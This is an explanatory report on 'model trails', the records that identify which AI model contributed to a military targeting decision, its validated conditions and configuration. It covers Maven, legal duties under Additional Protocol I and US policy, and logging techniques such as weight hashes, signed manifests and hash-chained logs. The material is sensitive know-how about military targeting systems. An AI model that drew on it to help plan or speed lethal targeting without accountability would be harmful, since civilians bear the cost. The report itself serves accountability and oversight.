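# Model trails for military AI: what to record about a targeting model and how to judge its use

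## What a model trail is and what it is meant to settle

A model trail is the record of an AI model's part in a military targeting decision. It covers which model ran, how its makers trained and altered it, what limits people placed on it, and where tests had shown it to work. After a strike, an investigator or commander may need this record to determine whether the software was working within its known limitations, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that from memory.

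### What AI does in targeting

Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, choosing the means, carrying out the attack and checking the result. Armed forces use several kinds of AI in this process, and they have little in common. Image detectors pick out vehicles, weapons or soldiers in sensor feeds. Other models analyse signals such as radar, audio and intercepted calls. Some tools nominate or recommend targets, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft briefings and reports. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these kinds and argues that a criticism of one often fails to carry over to another. The differences matter for records too. A detector may mistake a bus for an army truck, while a language model may mistranslate a message or invent a detail, so a log entry reading "AI-assisted" would be close to useless to anyone reviewing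 a strike.

Several models can feed a single decision. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional strike invented to show the dangers. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology it describes. In the story, software that compares satellite images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A language model translates an intercepted text from a regional dialect, with no translator on hand to check it. A scoring tool rates a local man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which meets the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirms the rating. Then a drone's vision software reports more trucks, and people loading crates. At least four models, each with its own weaknesses, have contributed by the time anyone recommends the strike.

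### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented real case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, cites Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's detectors were at work in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December of that year. Shabibi also recounts that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, a Maven detector flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, and the number of strikes its algorithms aided remains classified.

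The detector in that episode may have worked correctly, since there was a vehicle. But a detector's output cannot settle whether the vehicle was a lawful target.

Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. It combines radar, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare, it also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including which munitions to use. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, rank the targets by strategic importance, and get new lists based on damage reports within minutes of a strike.

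The first test by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that two years later, 20 people in the corps were doing the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It puts the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September.

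The war with Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury, came between those two dates. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The official US count for the first 38 days is 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. Officials credit Maven with helping to make that pace possible, but they have not said how many of the 13,000 an algorithm proposed, how many it only displayed, or which algorithm it was.

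Outsiders cannot tell which language model handled a given target in early March. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a court filing that US forces used Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to help deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in the war's first four days. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used it. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because the filing was meant to defend a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres. In September 2026 another senior official, Emil Michael, said that the Pentagon had made the mistake of being "solely reliant on one model", referring to Anthropic's. He told reporters, including Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon had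 moved Maven off Anthropic's models "months ago", after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael may have had an earlier period in mind, or Grok may have played only a marginal role in those four days.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who decide on the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The two differ in where they act in the targeting process and how they lead to harm. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision-support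 systems can shape an attack well before then, when staff are drawing up target lists and choosing weapons. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, an attack may follow at once, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if people act on it. The use of AI doesn't distinguish the two, because an autonomous weapon can work without it (some definitions include landmines).

Blanchard and Bruun warn that in practice the human may become a passive approver of whatever the system recommends. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how Maven automatically passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. The value of that approval depends on how much time and information the person has. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small". When an approver can check less,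 the result depends more on whether the model suited the task.

### An invented example: the truck detector

An image detector, version 3.2, that looks for military trucks in drone video is an example of a model, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from data. Training adjusts the model's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to fit an existing model to a particular task. Older decision-support software mostly followed fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of working out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A reviewer can check such a formula by reading it, but can learn almost nothing from reading a detector's weights, and so has to rely on the history of its training and testing.

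The detector gives each vehicle a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has shown that it matches observed accuracy, a property called calibration. The operators have set a threshold of 0.80, so a vehicle scoring 0.81 appears on the analyst's screen as a military truck and one scoring 0.79 does not.

The developers tested version 3.2 in the desert, in daylight. At the 0.80 threshold, it found 90% of military trucks and wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles. Validation is testing whether a system does its intended job in the conditions where it will be used. A model's validated conditions are the terrain, weather, sensors, targets and civilian surroundings in which the test results support using it. For this detector, those are desert and daylight.

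A unit then uses the detector in a snow-covered town. Roofs and bonnets are white, the light is flat, and delivery vans share the streets with army trucks. The data differs from what the developers trained and tested on, which is called distribution shift. There are no results for snow, so the 90% and the 2% may still hold or may be badly off. Suppose a strike on a flagged vehicle follows, and someone must later judge the detector's part in it.

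That person also needs the configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes the output. It includes how the system prepares the images, the threshold, the connected databases, the guardrails (limits on what the system may process, output or trigger) and, for a language model, the instructions it receives. The user can control much of this. For example, an existing Palantir tool searches the area around a proposed target for sites of concern, such as those on the US military's global no-strike list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that the customer chooses the search radius, the additional data sets and the number of checks. Two headquarters running identical software could therefore get different warnings about the same building.

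### Three trails, and the nearest established terms

The model trail is one of three records needed for a full account of the strike. The data trail records the intelligence and sensor data that went into the system for that decision, including the drone video, the time and place of filming, and any reports about the town. The decision trail records what people saw, asked, approved or rejected. In the truck case, it would show whether the analyst zoomed in on the vehicle or asked for a second view before passing it on.

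Different failures show up in different trails. If an old map marks a civilian building as military (the preliminary American explanation for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran), the data trail should reveal it. The decision trail would show that an approval was given in four seconds. The model trail would show that nobody had tested version 3.2 in snow, which a reviewer could miss by reading only the other two.

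A detailed log can hide this gap. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on records of automated decisions, points out that many logging systems record enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the model was fit for purpose. Running version 3.2 on the same frame with the same settings will produce the same flag. This confirms that the log is accurate but doesn't show whether anyone should have been using the detector in that town.

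The three records also have to be linked. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes a scheme from the SDA TAP Lab, a US Space Force software laboratory, that links each piece of data to the algorithms that produced and used it. Operators can trace a wrong recommendation back to the model or input that caused it. The paper also notes that existing approaches tend not to record the boundaries between systems that contribute to the same decision. In a platform like Maven, where one model's output may become another's input, errors could easily become untraceable at those boundaries.

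"Model trail" does not appear to be an established term in law, technical standards or military doctrine. The nearest equivalent is traceability, which *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. This is broader than a model trail because it includes human decisions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the word to mean that personnel can see which model, version, data provenance and rules shaped an output. Model lineage is narrower, covering only the earlier model that a model came from and the rounds of training that produced it. Provenance means the origin of a component, most often of data. The practice is patchy under any of these names. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled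 Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's main pathway for buying software and found that the pathway gave weak or no direction on model traceability.

### The four questions

From a good model trail, a reviewer should be able to answer four questions:

1. Which model ran?
2. What did people know about its limits?
3. Did they use it inside those limits?
4. Did it behave as it had in testing?

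The first questions are easy to answer for the truck detector. The unit ran version 3.2 at a threshold of 0.80. The model's test results covered only desert and daylight, but the unit used it in a snowy town, outside its validated conditions.

It is harder to tell whether the detector behaved as tested, and a single strike will rarely show it. Even in the desert, the detector wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in 50, so a wrong flag there would be a mistake, possibly a lethal one, but still consistent with the tests. To show that the detector had got worse, a reviewer would need its error rate over many vehicles to compare with the 2%. In the snow, a high error rate would show only that the detector did worse than in the desert, because nobody had established how well it should perform in winter.

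A detector may also give a correct output in conditions where nobody had grounds to trust it, or a wrong one well within the conditions it was validated for. A reviewer who looks only at the outcome will excuse the people in the first case and blame the machine in the second, and both judgments may be unfair.

### Known to whom

A known limitation is a weakness that someone documented before use, and it matters who knew about it. Suppose the developer's test report lists desert and daylight as the test conditions, but the report stays in the developer's files. The commander in the snowy town sees only a box around a vehicle and a score. An inquiry would then have to examine the handover from developer to commander. If the commander had read the report and gone ahead anyway, perhaps for good reasons, the inquiry would examine those reasons instead. Because the model, the image and the strike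 are identical in both cases, an inquiry can distinguish them only with a record of who received the warning, when, and in what words.

Commanders have some responsibility for asking. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), written for NATO's military leaders, warns that AI systems can fail unpredictably in conditions outside their training data, and says commanders should understand this well enough to demand transparency from vendors. But a general warning that a model may perform less well in unfamiliar conditions is little help in an operation, because it applies to every model. A commander can act on a specific entry such as "No test results for snow". That wording is also more exact than "performs badly in snow", which would report a weakness nobody has measured in this case.

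People on the ground can sometimes spot a model's limitations more easily than its developer can. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a hypothetical system for spotting temporary command centres whose training data does not sufficiently reflect local religious or cultural practices. The system might misclassify a peaceful gathering as enemy activity. A developer on another continent may not know about this gap, while an officer who has spent a month in the district could quickly point it out. Unless the record also includes the officer's warning, it will later seem that nobody knew about the limitation.

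## What law and policy require a military to record

The law of armed conflict has no explicit rule about model trails, or even logs. But without such records, several of its rules are hard to follow, and it is even harder to prove afterwards that anyone followed them. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain but not the United States, Israel or Iran. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds those three and overlaps with much of the protocol.

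### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no form for this review, and states need not publish the result. In practice, though, reviewers have to write down what they reviewed. If the file on the truck detector read only "vehicle recognition software, approved", and the developer later delivered version 3.3, nobody could tell whether the approval covered the new version. A usable file would name version 3.2, state its intended use, include the desert test results and list any conditions the lawyers attached.

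The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) says that Article 36 arguably also reflects customary law, which would oblige every state to review its weapons. Scholars dispute this customary status.

They also dispute whether the article covers decision-support software at all. On a narrow reading, a weapon is something that injures people or damages objects. A detector only draws a box on a screen, so an army would not have to review it, just as it would not have to review binoculars. On a broader reading, "means or method of warfare" includes software that changes how a force chooses what to attack, even if the software does not directly harm anyone.

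Assaad and Dorsey treat decision-support systems as covered by Article 36. That seems the better reading for a system like Maven, but a review might achieve less than its supporters hope. They point out that Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that generated targets in Gaza, could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. In their view, the problem lay mostly in how the military used the systems, particularly the volume and pace of the targets. A lawyer who examines the software before deployment does not see that volume or pace.

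A system's purpose can also change after the review. Assaad and Dorsey describe Maven's move from video analysis to targeting as "intention creep". They argue that such a change should trigger a new review, as should some changes to the model itself. That requires someone to notice the change, which is much easier if the original file states what the system was for.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time.

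In the snowy town, the commander's duty to verify depends partly on how far anyone could trust the detector's flag. If the commander knew that nobody had tested version 3.2 in snow, then checking with another sensor may have been a feasible precaution, and skipping that check may have been a breach. A snow test run a month after the strike may help to explain what happened, but it can't show what the commander should have known. The trail therefore has to preserve the test results and warnings as they stood on the day of the strike.

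How much a commander must know about a model is unsettled. One could argue that relying on a score of unknown reliability is itself a failure to verify, or that the law requires only reasonable judgement, since commanders have always relied on sources they couldn't fully check, such as informants. Assaad and Dorsey insist that the duty stays with the commander whatever the technology. They also doubt that anyone can build safeguards for proportionality (weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage) into software at all. If they are right about that, the record of the proportionality judgement belongs in the decision trail, because model documentation can't supply it.

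### The duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches and bring them to trial. Customary law also requires states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. Neither rule sets a retention period for data, but the duty to investigate implies a duty to keep the material an investigation would need, because an investigator can't examine settings that a system has overwritten.

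Lawyers disagree about what triggers the duty to investigate. On a strict view, only a credible allegation of a war crime does. Others hold that any strike with unexpected civilian deaths calls for at least a factual inquiry. The difference is large where AI is involved, because a war crime normally requires intent or, on some views, recklessness, and an honest mistake prompted by a faulty flag involves neither. On the strict view, an army might therefore never have to examine the detector, even though nobody can tell without an inquiry whether the mistake was honest or an officer ignored a warning about snow.

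### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known American policy text. It is internal Department of Defense policy rather than law, and it binds the whole department. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon system that uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank them counts as semi-autonomous.

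The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. It applies if version 3.2 runs on an armed drone as part of the drone's targeting equipment. It probably doesn't apply if the same version runs on an unarmed surveillance drone and a headquarters uses the flag to order an artillery strike, even though the error rate and the danger to the delivery van are the same.

Where the directive does apply, most of its language on records is general. Relevant personnel must be able to audit a system's data sources, and its design procedures and documentation must be transparent. AI capabilities must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout their life. The clearest record-keeping requirement covers exemptions from senior review. Acquisition guidance must require programmes to document any decision that a weapon does not need this review,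 once before formal development and again before fielding.

Senior review means approval by three top officials at each of those two stages. It applies to autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes, such as those that defend bases against incoming missiles, but not to semi-autonomous systems. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or intended operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. A move from desert to snow might well qualify. Applying that test requires a fairly exact record of the approved version.

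Other provisions require programmes to collect system data and test later changes after initial operational testing, as the Pentagon's chief operational tester directs. Commanders must use systems in ways consistent with how they were designed and tested, which they can hardly do without knowing the test conditions.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. Since the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, in unclassified form, with the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration. Nobody has to tell Congress if a waiver outlasts its expected period, a gap that Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

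### The 2026 memorandum and the fight over definitions

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Yearly revision creates a small record-keeping problem, since a reviewer will need to know which edition was in force on the date of a strike.

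The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but CSIS finds that people still read the definition as meaning drones and munitions, and proposes that it also cover software that commands those munitions. That would close part of the gap, but a tool like Maven, with a person approving each strike, would still fall outside the definition because the software doesn't engage anything without that person.

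The memorandum is broader than the directive because it covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, including decision support. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This implies keeping a record of every material change a vendor makes, because an official can't approve a change that nobody has described. The memorandum doesn't define "materially". Retraining the truck detector is surely a material change, but a vendor might not think the same of adjusting how the software sharpens images, even though this could alter the output just as much.

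The memorandum required the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs to produce standard test methods within 120 days. It also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which presupposes that someone has recorded those conditions. It rescinded the 2024 memorandum it replaced and its accompanying guidance, which had required agencies to keep yearly inventories of their high-impact AI uses. It binds federal agencies but gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

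### The test manual and the January strategy

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, covers live-fire tests and operational tests, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. Its procedures are binding within the department for programmes that the chief operational tester oversees, although that office lost much of its staff in 2025. A test report is among the most useful documents a model trail can contain, but no one has to write one for a system outside the office's oversight, which may include a small detector that a unit receives through a software update.

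The US military AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued as a memo on 9 January 2026, is mostly about speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its lines "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the test manual is set by statute, so their record-keeping provisions now look less secure.

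### The defence acts

The closest thing in US statute to a model-trail requirement is section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in December 2025. The section, listed in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include requirements for documenting how developers built a model, procedures for testing it, and time periods for validating it.

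The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must have assessed its major AI systems by January 2028. Until the team finishes, the law requires the Pentagon to create a documentation rule but doesn't require any programme to document its models. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and that developers release new frontier models many times a year. By January 2028, users may have long since replaced the models they had when the act passed.

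A system must have at least 500 users a year to count as major. Maven, with over 100,000, meets this threshold, but a detector used by 40 analysts would not, even if every one of its flags contributed to a strike. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess them.

Another provision unintentionally affects model trails. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, unless the secretary grants a waiver. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, fine-tune them and sell the result under another name, so the Pentagon can't be confident it is complying unless it knows which model a supplier started from.

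The fiscal 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. Basumallik and colleagues describe the earlier drafts from each chamber, which may differ a good deal from the final wording. The House draft would have required procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end the use of force with AI-enabled systems. This decision-trail requirement would be useful, but it would not identify the model they were using. The drafts also had provisions on reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. An incident report is more useful if it identifies the model version, since other units may be running the same one.

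### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is mandatory within the ministry, though not law. It covers AI across defence rather than weapons alone, so whether decision support counts as a weapon matters less. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The rulebook puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, which require systems to be "demonstrably reliable" and the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of them. A supplier needs test results to demonstrate reliability, and anyone interpreting those results needs to know the test conditions.

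The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative from 2023 that more than 50 states have endorsed. It expressly includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states say that their defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI. The wording is close to that of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The declaration is not binding and has no mechanism for checking whether states follow it.

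States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons and that states should review new ones. The principles do not mention logs or version records. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument. The group's last scheduled session before its deadline ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, ahead of a review conference in November. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. The talks are about autonomous weapons, so whatever they produce will not cover decision-support systems.

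### What acquisition rules require: the Lugo and Davis study

For most US military software, the documents that programme managers must produce depend on acquisition rules. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget, so these rules now matter more for it. In June 2026, Lugo and Davis asked what a conscientious team would find if it tried to follow them.

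Their method, policy scenario analysis, applies real policy to an imaginary case to find where the instructions are missing. The imaginary programme, Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front line with poor connections. For comparison, they applied the same method to a second imaginary programme, a flight planner that uses fixed rules to work out fuel-efficient routes. If the guidance were adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the problem would be how the guidance deals with AI rather than general vagueness.

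The study followed both programmes through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software pathway and checked 20 main policy documents for guidance on five matters. Guidance counted as "explicit" if it contained a direct mandate, a named role, a decision trigger or specific required content. It was "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for programmes to apply consistently, and "absent" if a team would find nothing meaningful when it had to decide.

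For Targeting AI, existing guidance explicitly covered only testing, and even that relied on supplementary guidance that a programme office could easily overlook. It partly covered data governance, lifecycle management, human oversight, and cybersecurity and traceability. For the flight planner, existing guidance was generally sufficient.

On traceability, Lugo and Davis found strong rules on securing the software and its supply chain, but no clear requirement for a record at each release that links the versions of the data, training settings, weights, software dependencies and deployed configuration. Ordinary version control can be enough for conventional software, but a programme can track a model's code perfectly and still lose its training data and settings.

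Suppose the truck detector starts flagging delivery vans after an update. The cause might be a bug in the code, sabotaged training images, altered weights or a fault in another supplier's component. Lugo and Davis warn that without the linked record, a team may be unable to tell such causes apart or to go back with confidence to the last version that worked. They recommend making the link mandatory within an AI-specific branch of the pathway.

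One person did all the coding for the study, because only one of its two authors had acquisition expertise, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have given the same ratings. The study covers planning documents, not what programmes do in practice, and a good office may well keep the linked record without being told to. Its list of documents, from November 2025, leaves out Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual. Including the directive would probably not have changed the traceability result, since it requires auditable data sources but no release-level link.

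The table below compares the main trail items with six of the instruments. "Required" means the text calls for documentation or data on the item, at least in general terms. "Implied" means complying, or showing compliance, would be hard without a record. The ratings are judgements, and a lawyer could reasonably rate several of the "implied" entries differently.

| Trail item | Article 36 | Article 57 | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | Section 1533 | Political Declaration |
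|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Binding on* | *States in the protocol* | *States in the protocol* | *US defence department* | *US agencies* | *US defence department, by statute* | *Nobody* |
| Exact model version | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Training data and development history | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Required, once the framework exists | Required |
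| Guardrails and thresholds | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| Test results and validated conditions | Implied | Implied | Required | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Changes after fielding | Implied | Implied | Required | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Warnings passed to users | Absent | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Release-level link between data, training settings, weights and deployed configuration | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

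## Identifying the exact model that ran

Lugo and Davis found that US acquisition guidance doesn't clearly require a record linking a release's data, weights and settings. But the tools for making one already exist, and most come from ordinary software security. Engineers can tie an output to one model by giving the model a version number, hashing its weights, signing a list of everything that runs with it, and having the software write a log entry for each output.

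### From a version number to a log entry

People choose version numbers, and they can give the same number to two different models. A developer might fix a small fault in truck detector 3.2, rebuild it and ship it as 3.2 again. Two drones would then report the same version while running different weights.

A cryptographic hash identifies the exact file that holds a model's weights. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has published two different files that share a SHA-256 hash. So if the hash of the weights on a drone matches the one in the developer's archive, the files are identical.

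A matching hash doesn't show whether the model is any good, who made it, or whether the drone used that file on a given frame. A mismatch can be harmless, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that explaining a change revealed by a hash requires the content itself. The developer therefore has to keep both the weights and the hash of every version that has been used.

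A signed component list, or software bill of materials, covers the rest of the system. It gives the version and hash of each part, often in a standard format such as CycloneDX. The supplier signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed this exact list. The checker needs to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because a forger could sign a false list and attach their own key. For that reason, the logging prototype in Beshane (2026), *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, never accepts a key just because it came with the signature.

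The software should write the log entry when it produces an output, and identify the model by a hash of the weights it has loaded. If it instead copies a version number such as "3.2" from a settings file, any error in that file will carry over into the log. Beshane's prototype doesn't verify the model identity it receives, so it could sign and preserve a false name. Proving that a particular model computed an output would require something stronger, such as trusted hardware that measures the software it runs.

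### A manifest and a log entry for the truck detector

A manifest is the signed component list together with the settings in force. A short one for the detector might contain the following (the hashes here are invented and shortened).

| Manifest field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Truck detector 3.2 | The name people use |
| Weights | SHA-256 9f2c…e41a | Identifies the exact weights file |
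| Preprocessing | Version 1.4, SHA-256 77b0…13cd | Fixes how the software resizes and sharpens each frame |
| Numerical format | FP16 | Fixes how the chip rounds numbers |
| Runtime | Library 2.8 on chip type K | Identifies the software and hardware doing the calculation |
| Threshold | 0.80 | The score above which a vehicle appears on screen |
| Guardrails | Rule set 7, SHA-256 b81e…20f6 | Identifies the limits in force |
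| Connected databases | None | Rules out a map or list as an influence; a blank would leave doubt |
| Training record | File 3.2-T | Points to the data and fine-tuning history |
| Test report | File 3.2-V: desert, daylight | Points to the validated conditions |
| Signatures | Developer, 3 November 2025; unit, 9 January 2026 | The developer vouches for the model, the unit for its threshold |

The manifest stays the same until someone changes a component or a setting. The log grows with every output. This is the entry for the vehicle in the snowy town:

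| Log field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,211 | Makes a missing entry visible |
| Time | 14 January 2026, 09:42:17 UTC | Lets a reviewer match the output to the strike |
| Device | Ground station 7 | Identifies the machine that ran the model |
| Manifest | SHA-256 c05d…8a92 | Links the entry to the full configuration |
| Weights loaded | SHA-256 9f2c…e41a | Exposes a device whose weights differ from its manifest |
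| Input | Frame 31,877, SHA-256 41d9…b7e0 | Links the entry to the video in the data trail |
| Output | Military truck, score 0.8127, position in frame | Preserves the result before the screen rounds it to 0.81 |
| Display | Threshold 0.80; shown | Records whether the output reached the analyst |
| Previous entry | SHA-256 e6a1…5c38 | Chains this entry to the one before |
| This entry | SHA-256 08f4…d92b | Seals the contents, including the previous hash |

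The last two fields form a hash chain. If someone changes the threshold in entry 48,211 to 0.85, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 48,212, so hiding the change requires recomputing every later hash as well. A person who controls the whole log could do this, so another organisation should regularly receive and keep the latest hash.

Most of these fields have counterparts in recent proposals. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends a core of event number, time, system, actor, identifiers for the model, data and deployment, and the two chained hashes. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* adds the confidence score and a hash of the configuration. It requires ten fields in every entry, but requires the model's identity only at the two more detailed of its three levels. Omitting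 it may be reasonable for millions of routine payment checks, but a targeting log without it doesn't serve its main purpose. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, has a stricter log, meant to let an auditor reconstruct a decision with the exact software build that made it.

### Why the weights alone don't fix the output

Two ground stations with identical copies of the detector's weights could still give the same truck different scores. If one station shrinks each frame before analysing it, the truck occupies fewer pixels and might score 0.74 instead of 0.81. With a threshold of 0.85, neither station would show the analyst a detection of the truck.

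A language model's output depends on even more besides its weights, including the prompt and any connected databases. Asking for "possible" rather than "confirmed" military vehicles can change the list it returns, and so can an overnight database update. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which uses language models to look for hazards in system designs, saves a manifest with its own version, the model, the randomness settings and hashes of the main input texts. By default, it keeps only hashes of the prompts and answers, to limit the data it stores. A targeting log needs the full text, stored under restricted access, because nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash.

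Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Chips round the numbers in a model's calculations, and two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, round them differently. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same language models in both formats on identical hardware. The models always chose the most likely next word, which should remove any randomness, but the two formats still produced different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

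Most of this happens because the two most likely words sometimes have almost equal scores. A rounding difference can then reverse their order, and every later word follows from different text. For one model, 19% of answers to a set of maths problems switched between right and wrong. The models were small, so the rates may not hold for the much larger ones in current use.

Computing in 32 bits reduces the problem. With one model, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that over 90% of outputs diverged across system configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% in 32-bit format. Computing in 32 bits is also slower, and Du and colleagues measured a 38% delay on one type of chip.

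Rounding should usually change a detector's score only slightly, because a detector doesn't build its output word by word, as a language model does. The change would matter only for a vehicle whose score is very close to the threshold.

### What a replay can establish

In a replay, a reviewer runs the recorded model on the recorded input under the recorded settings and compares the result with the log. This works best for a model like the truck detector. If the archived weights and stored frame reproduce the logged score of 0.8127, the records are consistent. Another version of the model would be unlikely to produce the same four digits by chance, which is a good reason to log the unrounded score. If the replay gives 0.64, at least one record is wrong. The device may have loaded other weights, or the archive may hold a compressed copy of the frame.

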